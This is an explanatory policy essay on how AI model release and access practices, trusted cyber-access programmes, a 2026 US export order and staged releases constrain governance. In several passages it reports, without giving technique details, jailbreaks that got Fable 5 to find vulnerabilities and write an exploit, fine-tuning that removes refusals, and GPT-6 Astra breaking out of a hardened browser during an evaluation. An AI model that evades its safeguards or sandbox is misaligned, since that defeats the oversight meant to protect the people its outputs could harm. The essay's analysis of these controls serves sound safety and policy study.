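# How access controls, release practices and verification methods limit the options for governing AI models

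## Access, release and verification, and why they limit what a rule can do

AI governance means making, carrying out and enforcing decisions about artificial intelligence. The rules come from legislatures, regulators, courts, treaties and the companies that build the systems. Most of these rules assume that the provider has certain technical capabilities. For example, a provider can stop serving a class of customers only if it can identify them, and it can withdraw a product only if it still controls it. Either assumption can fail for an AI model, and whether it does depends largely on how the developer released the model.

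### What a developer can share

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by automatic learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. The learning produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Someone who obtains only the weights therefore gets the model without the filter.

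A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls. People reach it through an app or through an API, a programming interface that lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can filter inputs and outputs and watch accounts for misuse, as well as training the model to refuse certain requests. Sophisticated attackers still get past these safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, runs on the user's own hardware without the provider's filters or monitoring. The refusal training remains in the weights, but users can get round it by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, points out.

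A developer can release more than a model's outputs and weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the parts into three overlapping groups: the model itself, which people may query, adapt or examine; material that helps outsiders judge its risks, such as training data, documentation and test results; and material that helps them rebuild it, such as training code and configuration settings. A developer can share some of these and withhold others. For example, it may let customers fine-tune a model through an API without releasing the weights, or publish the weights but keep the training data secret.

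Different people can have different access to the same model. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, describe access as a combination of three choices: which aspect of the model is accessed, what the recipient may do with it (sample outputs, inspect, fine-tune, modify), and which group receives it, from company staff and government institutes to auditors and the public. A statute that only tells a developer to "give access" leaves all three choices open, and each affects what an outside evaluator can establish.

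### From closed to open

Solaiman arranged release options along a gradient of six levels, based on models released between 2018 and 2022. The examples are old, but the levels are still useful.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example at first release | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Staged | Successive releases over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Whether and when to take the next step |
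| Hosted | An app or web page for inputs and outputs | Midjourney's image generator | Accounts, filters, continued availability |
| API | Queries from other software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, with rate limits and records of use |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B | The withheld components and the licence terms |
| Fully open | All components | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Almost nothing by technical means |

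Staged release doesn't fit neatly among these levels, because it describes a sequence over time and may end at any of the others. Gating, which means admitting only approved people, can also apply at more than one level. Solaiman regards it as workable for a hosted model, where the deployer can revoke access, but unreliable for a download, because a recipient can send the file to someone else. Gating a download still makes the model somewhat harder to get.

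For lawmakers, the important distinction is between models available only through an API and models people can download. A developer can change its mind about offering API access. Once a model can be downloaded, as Kembery and colleagues stress, people can copy it worldwide and keep it indefinitely, so a poor decision in one country creates a risk in all of them.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind hosted access. Structured access means letting people use or study a model only through an interface that limits what they can do with it. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building another like it. Without this second kind, use controls do little, because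 a user who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it. Shevlane compares structured access to a laboratory that prints DNA to order, which screens each order and ships the product without giving customers the printer.

Shevlane's argument depends on the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Developers had mostly asked which information to publish and which to withhold. For know-how, Shevlane argues, no amount of disclosure permits only the beneficial uses. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users needed that code to do anything with the model, and those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Published information is also hard to control because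 the publisher cannot revoke it and recipients can pass it on. If the developer hosts the model instead, people can use it without receiving a copy of the weights.

A developer that hosts its model can also wait for bad effects to show, then narrow what the model offers or withdraw it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this idea with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible.

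The obvious objection to these controls is that they concentrate power in a few companies. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user do as they like but gives them no share in setting common rules. Those who want democratic rules, he argues, should have governments or independent bodies set them and make developers apply them. This is a good reply where a government has done so. Elsewhere, a company with a commercial interest still decides who gets which capabilities. Kembery and colleagues list other harms of overly tight access, including delayed safety research and useful applications that never get built.

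### Why a released model may still be out of reach

Release determines whether a component is available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes three further factors that affect whether people can use it. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, the skill a user needs and restrictions by age or country. Utility covers what the user gets out of the component, such as which languages it handles well and how long an input it accepts.

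An open-weight model can be free to download but expensive to run. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost roughly $25,000 each in early 2025, or about $200,000 in total before servers and electricity. Running it at full precision with the longest inputs took twelve. DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, needed about $256,000 of processors. But DeepSeek's own API sold v3's output for $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments), and a small model distilled from (trained to imitate) the related model R1 could run on a personal computer.

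Many users of a large open-weight model will rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor and block their accounts. Much of the use of even a published model may therefore pass through companies that can control it. This control will not stop a well-funded user who owns the hardware, and it matters less as smaller models improve. A closed model with a good chat page can be more accessible, including to malicious people with little skill, than an open model that requires an engineer and a rack of processors. A rule that applies only to open models may therefore miss the use its drafters were worried about.

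### Nine instruments and four questions

Governments can regulate AI models in several ways. A disclosure duty requires a developer to report or publish facts about a model, and an audit has an independent party check them. Pre-release review requires a finished model to be tested, and sometimes approved, before people can use it. Licensing prohibits an activity without a permit. Limits on users restrict whom a provider may serve and what it may offer them. Export controls restrict what may cross a border or reach a foreign national; the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022. A withdrawal order requires a provider to stop offering a model that people already use. Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it, but lets them decide what precautions to take. Agreements between states commit governments to limits, and each government will want to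 check compliance on the others' territory.

Whether any of these can work is partly an engineering question, studied in the field of technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. This work can identify where intervention is needed, inform the choice between policies, and provide new means of enforcement. The paper organizes problems by target (data, computing power, models and algorithms, deployment) and by capacity, such as assessment, access, verification and security. One example is watermarking, which places an imperceptible signal in AI-generated content that a detector can pick up. Policymakers embraced it early, while it remained unclear whether the available methods could do what policymakers wanted. The paper warns against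 expecting technical fixes to settle what are often disputes about values, and notes that a mechanism for monitoring large computing clusters could also be used to spy on people who use such hardware lawfully.

Much of this comes down to four questions that one can put to any proposed rule.

A rule's control point is the place where someone can enforce it, usually an account system, a data centre or a download site. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, urges researchers to look beyond the model to the surrounding system, the company, the AI agent and the cloud, because a growing share of performance comes from what people build around a model.

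Existing law is weaker than it looks when it comes to verifying compliance. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking the figure a developer reports.

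A log of requests might settle a case, but it is unclear who can obtain that evidence, because the log is stored on the provider's server and is full of customers' private text.

Regulators make mistakes by being too strict or too lenient, and how a model is released affects whether anyone can undo them. A provider can reopen an account it closed wrongly, but nobody can take back model weights after they are published.

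Suppose a law requires the provider of a hosted model to close, within 24 hours, any account that a court names. The provider can do this through its account system, and an inspector can verify the closure by demanding the access log and attempting a test login. If the court reverses itself, the provider can restore the account. This rule is feasible, but it applies only to accounts, so a banned person may open another under a borrowed name.

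Suppose a law requires the developer of an open-weight model to ensure that no copy remains in use if a regulator later finds the model dangerous. The upload is the last point at which the developer can control every copy, so a finding made after publication cannot undo the release. The developer can prove that it deleted the file from its own page, but not that no copies remain on private drives. An inspector could not establish that either without searching computers all over the world. A narrower law could require download sites and hosting companies to stop offering the model, which would reduce casual use but would not stop determined users.

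### Impossible, or merely hard

Recalling every copy of a model is strictly impossible, because no amount of money or time would achieve it. Opponents of a rule often also use "impossible" for measures that are costly, slow or intrusive, which call for different responses. Sorting customers by nationality is expensive and inconvenient, and a provider that has not prepared for it may find it quicker to shut everyone out, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports the company did with two models that June. Chips that count their own operations, so that an inspector could verify the size of a training run, would take years to introduce. Ansari's hardware paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of them are in use. Reading users' requests to a model is technically easy but directly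 affects their privacy.

Feasibility also depends on who is trying to get around the rule. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (two to three years), in need of research (five to ten years) and speculative. For fifteen of them, the underlying technology was already in commercial production, though not necessarily as a finished system of oversight. The ratings are one author's; a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The mechanisms rated as ready were ready only where the company running the model cooperated and its users had low to medium capability. Ansari judged no mechanism adequate against a capable state running the model itself. An identity check or log may therefore be enough for a domestic consumer rule but useless for a treaty between rivals.

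Technical feasibility is only one of the constraints. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes governance choices as often being a trilemma between technical feasibility, legal and ethical legitimacy, and economic viability.

A law can also require developers to build the control it depends on. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The government revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari treats it as a working precedent and rates such checks as near-term because each provider can carry them out, although customers who spread their work over several providers remain a difficulty. Shevlane suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, which would create a source of evidence where none exists. Such duties can shape future models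 and chips, but they do nothing about weights that are already public. They can also come too late. Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few firms make the advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as the controls would take to develop and install.

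## Deciding who may use a hosted model, and withdrawing it

The provider of a hosted model can decide whether to answer each request, but it often has only a rough idea of who is asking. Suppose an analyst on a hospital's security team asks a model for code that proves an attacker could exploit a flaw in the hospital's records software. Someone planning to break into the hospital's systems might send the same words, so the provider has to rely on what it knows about the account to tell the two apart.

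### One request, from account to suspension

A provider learns very little about a user who opens an account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, texts a code to the new user's phone, and so learns that somebody could read messages on that phone. If the number already belongs to another account, Anthropic's support staff can unlink it, and the user can then verify a new account with it.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company checks a user's identity only in some cases, for example before it opens certain capabilities. The user must show a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. This gives Anthropic good evidence of the user's name and face. Anthropic may still not know the user's nationality, because it accepts driving licences, which many countries issue to residents whatever their citizenship. It also can't tell who will use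 the account later, since accounts can be lent, sold or stolen.

If the hospital applies as an organization, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, and for a document from the person applying. This identifies the hospital, but Anthropic still relies on the hospital to vouch for the analyst. When OpenAI introduced a similar check for its API, an industry analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organizations but not their individual users.

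The provider records its decision about who may use a model as a permission tier, an account setting that determines which models the account can reach and how strictly the safeguards apply. Software usually identifies its account with an API key, a long password sent with each request. Anyone who copies the key gets the same access as the account.

Next, classifiers examine the request. These are smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and outputs. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company set them for Claude Fable 5, one of its two most capable models that June. They block clearly dangerous requests, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a further band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A user who finds a jailbreak (a technique for getting round the safeguards) may then reach only that last band. The margin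 also blocks a good deal of legitimate work. The classifiers would probably block the hospital analyst's request on an ordinary account, and trusted tiers exist to let such requests through.

The provider then keeps a record. For Fable 5, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could research and respond to jailbreaks. With a log, the provider can spot a pattern that no single request shows, such as one account probing forty hospitals. But someone has to be able to read the log, and Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to models, does not yet support human review of automated warnings. Anthropic therefore offers its vetting programme there only to organizations that it has already exempted from data retention.

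If the provider finds abuse in the log, it can lower the account's tier, block its access to a model or close it. OpenAI warns customers that changes to a project's access can take about 15 minutes to apply. A banned user may return under another name.

Intermediaries make all of this harder. Suppose the hospital has no account and instead buys a records tool whose maker reaches the model through a cloud platform. The model's provider may then see only the toolmaker's key, so it can't tell the analyst from a colleague abroad or an intruder using a stolen hospital password. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, may send the request that matters hours after the person who started the task has left. The National Law Review warned companies in June 2026 that export rules could reach internal tools, agents and any system that passes prompts to a controlled model,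 so checking direct logins would not be enough. A provider can either ask each intermediary to identify its users and trust the answers, or forbid intermediaries.

### How trusted access programmes sort their users

The large American developers mostly forbid the use of their models' most dangerous capabilities. They run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the public does not get, and these have so far concentrated on cybersecurity.

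OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, offered two tiers at the end of November 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on an organization's own systems and for controlled vulnerability research. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests from users in either tier, while GPT-6.2 Astra relaxes its standard safeguards only for Red users. A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red access and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

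After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the user then has to switch it on for the request. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes this as a government ID check with know-your-customer screening, the kind banks use. They also need a physical security key that holds a login credential nobody can copy off it. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one. A thief now needs the key as well as the password, but the owner can still give the key to someone else.

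Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organizations, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owners' permission. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every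 applicant together with the US government.

Google launched its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September 2026 for what Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* calls a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Accepted organizations must limit access to their internal security teams, authenticate each user and track what employees do with the model, which makes them responsible for overseeing use that Google cannot see.

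| Programme | Who can join | Levels | Serving other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Individuals (Blue only), companies, governments | Blue and Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | No resale, embedding or customer access; a partner programme handles outside work |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Individuals (Defense only), organizations | Defense, Red Team (up to 75 users), Specialized (up to 25) | Separate approval for each service; no products that customers can prompt |
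| Google's Fairwind Program | Organizations, through Google Cloud | Selected partners receive a specialized cyber model | No sharing, redistribution or sale |

Anthropic's rules on serving others show how a provider can let some intermediaries use its model and still know who is using it. In a managed service, the approved firm's own staff operate the model and give the customer only a finished report or repaired code. The customer never types a prompt, so only people Anthropic has approved use the model. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers give the model instructions.

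Much of the vetting still relies on applicants' own statements. Organizations attest that they have the required security controls, and a testing team confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The technical controls are stricter. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator of an organization in the upper two tiers counts towards the user limit, and if the organization exceeds that limit, all its workspaces are cut off until the number falls back within it.

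Vetting can wrongly approve or reject applicants. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed some individual Blue accounts that had been through it. Their owners were invited to reapply, with no guarantee of success. When an applicant is rejected, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company expects these measures, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse but not to prevent all of it. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 allowed no such margin for error.

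### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved it, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

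At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which drew on a copy of the letter, Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The restriction also covered deemed exports, meaning the transfer of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees there. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, put the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes.

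Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), an AFP story, reports the company's explanation that it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. Anthropic later said that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It already checked some users' documents, but complying would have required knowing the citizenship of every customer and every customer's employee on a Friday evening.

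The software developer Willison (2026) recorded the moment of withdrawal with a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script received an answer just before 9:58 pm Eastern and an error a minute later, with advice to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That was a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived, well past the 90-minute deadline described by the firm Spencer Fane. Either the deadline was less strict than the firm describes, or switching off a popular model takes a while even when nobody has to sort the users. Anthropic also had to involve its distributors. The Indian Express relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic had asked Amazon Web Services to revoke access in every region.

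#### The government's reasons

According to Just Security, the government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis, so the available information comes from leaked letters, unnamed officials and Anthropic. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*, an administration official told Axios that the more immediate cause was another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

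These explanations are compatible if officials feared that foreign spies would use the jailbreak. But a ban based on nationality is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, which would work equally well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service can buy or borrow an American's account. The government's motive is also hard to judge from outside because it was already in conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

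#### Anthropic's objections and the experts' views

Anthropic complied but disputed the order. When it shut the models down, it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic also argued that no provider can currently make a model immune to all jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

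The comparison with weaker models is the strongest of these points because it would mean the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That is a separate claim, and the comparison still has no outside confirmation.

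More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Export law specialists raised a separate objection, telling Reuters that the export regulations do not control remote access, which is the only kind of access that customers of a hosted model have. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover mere use.

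An essay published by the Harvard Law Review considers avoiding this difficulty by treating the model's output, which does reach the user, as the export. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any controlled output, and outputs that nobody has generated yet amount at most to potential access. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, has said that potential access does not count as a release of technology. Putting the models themselves on the government's list of controlled items might have been a firmer route.

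The decision also involved little formal procedure. Commerce regularly writes privately to chip companies to tell them that particular exports to China need a licence, but an expert cited by Reuters said this was the first time it had used its authority over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

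#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic could provide it, without a licence, to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. More than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to a Reuters source cited in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. A provider could carry out this rule by checking organizations against a list, without checking the nationality of their employees.

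The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts this 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return on the cloud platforms later. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

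Fable 5 came back to users worldwide, with no nationality check. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which CNA quoted, said that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the models' risks. The visible changes were to the safeguards and to the company's cooperation with officials, which suggests that such changes could have handled the problem from the start, perhaps with a shorter interruption or none. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce.

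### Why a rule without tolerance leads to a shutdown

In an invented example, a provider in Anthropic's position hosts a model with 1,000,000 accounts, each used by one person. Foreign nationals hold 300,000 of them. The provider's nationality check wrongly passes 1% of the foreign nationals and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else.

- Foreign nationals who still have access: 300,000 × 0.01 = 3,000
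- Entitled users shut out: 700,000 × 0.02 = 14,000

This check keeps out 99% of the people it should and admits 98% of the rest, which would be respectable for most purposes. But under an order that forbids access by any foreign national, it leaves 3,000 violations, each of which might bring a penalty.

A better check doesn't solve the problem. To expect fewer than one violation, the provider would need to wrongly pass fewer than one foreign national in 300,000. Even with an error rate of one in a million, there is about a 26% chance that at least one person gets through, assuming the errors are independent. Demanding more documents and rejecting every doubtful case would shut out more entitled users. If the order allows no errors, the provider can be certain of complying only by blocking everybody.

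That setting excludes all 700,000 entitled users. Compared with the imperfect check, it excludes another 686,000 people to prevent 3,000 violations, or about 229 people per violation. A government might think this worthwhile if a single foreign user could do catastrophic harm, but it would then have to explain why the same harm would be tolerable from one of the 700,000 entitled users.

The real case was worse than the example because many accounts belong to companies, and a single company account may serve thousands of people whom the provider has never identified. Anthropic also had no time to run a check. With several months, it could have collected documents from individuals and required companies to certify their staff, and it might have kept the models open to most Americans, though the order would still have made it answerable for every mistake.

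A workable version of the rule would state how much error is allowed. It could require the provider to check documents to a given standard, keep records of the checks and close any account it discovers it approved by mistake. The 3,000 would then be a measure of how well the check works, and a regulator could require the provider to reduce it. The government could also have defined permitted users by their organization, as it did two weeks later.

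Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. If no safeguard is perfect, an order to withdraw every jailbroken model would eventually remove all models. Anthropic is therefore drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high threshold for withdrawal, which is a reason for a regulator to set it instead.

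### What hosting permits, and who pays for it

Hosting makes it practical to give different users different rights, provided that the law defines each class of user by something the provider can establish in advance, such as being an organization on a list, being an adult or holding a professional accreditation. With preparation, providers could also establish nationality, at least for people who hold their own accounts. If the law defines a class by intention, such as "defenders", providers have to rely on evidence like certificates and client references, some of which a patient impostor can acquire.

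A law could also require providers to keep requests from the most sensitive tiers for a fixed period and to record who switched on the reduced safeguards. These records reliably identify accounts and organizations, but an investigator will often also need the customer's records to trace a request to a person. Google implicitly recognizes this by requiring its partners to track their employees.

Rapid withdrawal is the clearest advantage of hosting. The June case shows that a provider can remove a model used by hundreds of millions of people within an evening and restore it when the government reverses its decision. Withdrawal stops future answers, but it doesn't retrieve the code and advice that users have already received or undo any copying of the model's abilities through its API. An order also has to reach the distributors. The National Law Review advised companies to look for aliases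 and fallback settings that might still lead to a suspended model, and to ask whether their vendors could keep routing requests to it.

A sudden withdrawal disrupts customers. A hospital whose software depends on the model may have to switch to another overnight, before testing whether the replacement behaves the same way. Notice periods would help in ordinary cases, but in an emergency they would delay a withdrawal that needs to be immediate.

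Identity checks and retained prompts both reduce users' privacy. The checks produce images of documents and faces. In Anthropic's case, a contractor called Persona holds these images, and Anthropic can consult them, for instance when a user appeals. Anthropic may also have to disclose them in response to valid legal demands. When the checks appeared, TechRadar reported that users were uneasy about the storage and possible reuse of this data. Retained prompts may reveal even more, since they can contain a company's source code or a patient's details.

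Some of this exposure is avoidable. When Anthropic only needs to know that a user is an adult, the firm Yoti performs the check, deletes the images and reports a pass or a fail. A similar service could confirm citizenship without showing the AI company the user's passport. Someone must still see the document, and once it is deleted, nobody can re-examine a disputed result. A law that requires proof of each check is therefore hard to reconcile with one that requires the provider to hold as little personal data as possible.

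Foreign users have the least protection. The June order cut off people who had done nothing wrong, including legal residents of the United States, and The Indian Express reported that Dean Ball, a former White House official, thought users might even have to prove their citizenship. Companies' own rules have a similar effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against diversion are sensible, but they also mean that a competent security team may be refused because of its country's laws, even though the hospitals it protects face the same attackers as hospitals elsewhere.

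Access rules can also affect competition. Established security firms already have the certificates and public credits that Anthropic asks for, while a new firm must wait a year before its registration counts. The bans on resale matter more. They are justified on safety grounds, since a provider can't vet users it can't see, but the provider may also sell security tools of its own. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced the model's addition to the company's product Claude Security. OpenAI has Daybreak, and Google has CodeMender. A start-up that wants to build a rival tool on one of these models needs permission from the company it would compete with. A law that relies on such programmes could at least require published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to somebody outside the company.

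## Releasing a model in stages

An access programme limits who may use a capability today, while in a staged release the developer gives a model to a small group first and to others later. The early stages give the developer time to learn how the model behaves, or give other people time to prepare for it.

### Planning the stages

The developer first chooses who gets early access, and the right choice depends on what the stage is for. If it wants to find faults in the model, it needs testers who will try hard to break it. It should include software companies if the aim is to let them repair their products before attackers can use the same model to find flaws in them. The developer then has to decide what to measure, which results would justify widening access, and which would require a return to the previous stage.

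Suppose a developer hosts a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and gives 40 software companies access to it. Each week, the developer counts how many severe flaws the companies have confirmed, how many they have patched, and any new jailbreaks. It will admit 2,000 more organizations once the companies have patched 90% of the severe flaws and two weeks have passed without a serious jailbreak. It will shrink the group if somebody steals an account or completely bypasses the safeguards.

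A small first group is good for finding technical faults, but an absence of misuse in that group is weak evidence about how the public will behave. If one user in 10,000 has bad intentions, a random group of 40 has about a 0.4% chance of including such a user, and a group of 2,000 has about an 18% chance. The chance is probably even lower for the first 40, because the developer picked them because it trusted them.

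### Staging by user, by function and by size

The invented plan stages the release by user, admitting some users before others but giving them all the same model. A developer can also stage a release by function, making the model widely available but withholding some of its capabilities, or by size, publishing smaller, weaker versions before larger, stronger ones.

GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, is the best-known case of a model released in stages by size. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, in February of that year and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between those two releases, it could watch what people did with the weaker versions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) places this release among the early alternatives to simply publishing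 or withholding a model.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. People could download each version, so OpenAI couldn't reverse a release and could only decide whether to make the next one. Size is also only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained later may outperform a large old one. Developers of hosted models now mostly stage releases by gradually expanding who can use a model and which functions are available, and they can reverse either change.

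### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. This test result delayed even the first stage of release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would test more, slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements.

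"Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

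Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected that its training data included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

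The release began two days later. Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The cyber functions had a slower timetable. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, would follow. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could meanwhile use Astra for common defensive tasks.

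Staging by function let OpenAI sell Astra for ordinary work before deciding who should have access to the exploits. This approach depends on the model's safeguards, though, because a working jailbreak in effect gives a user access to functions reserved for a later stage. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI flags as high risk.

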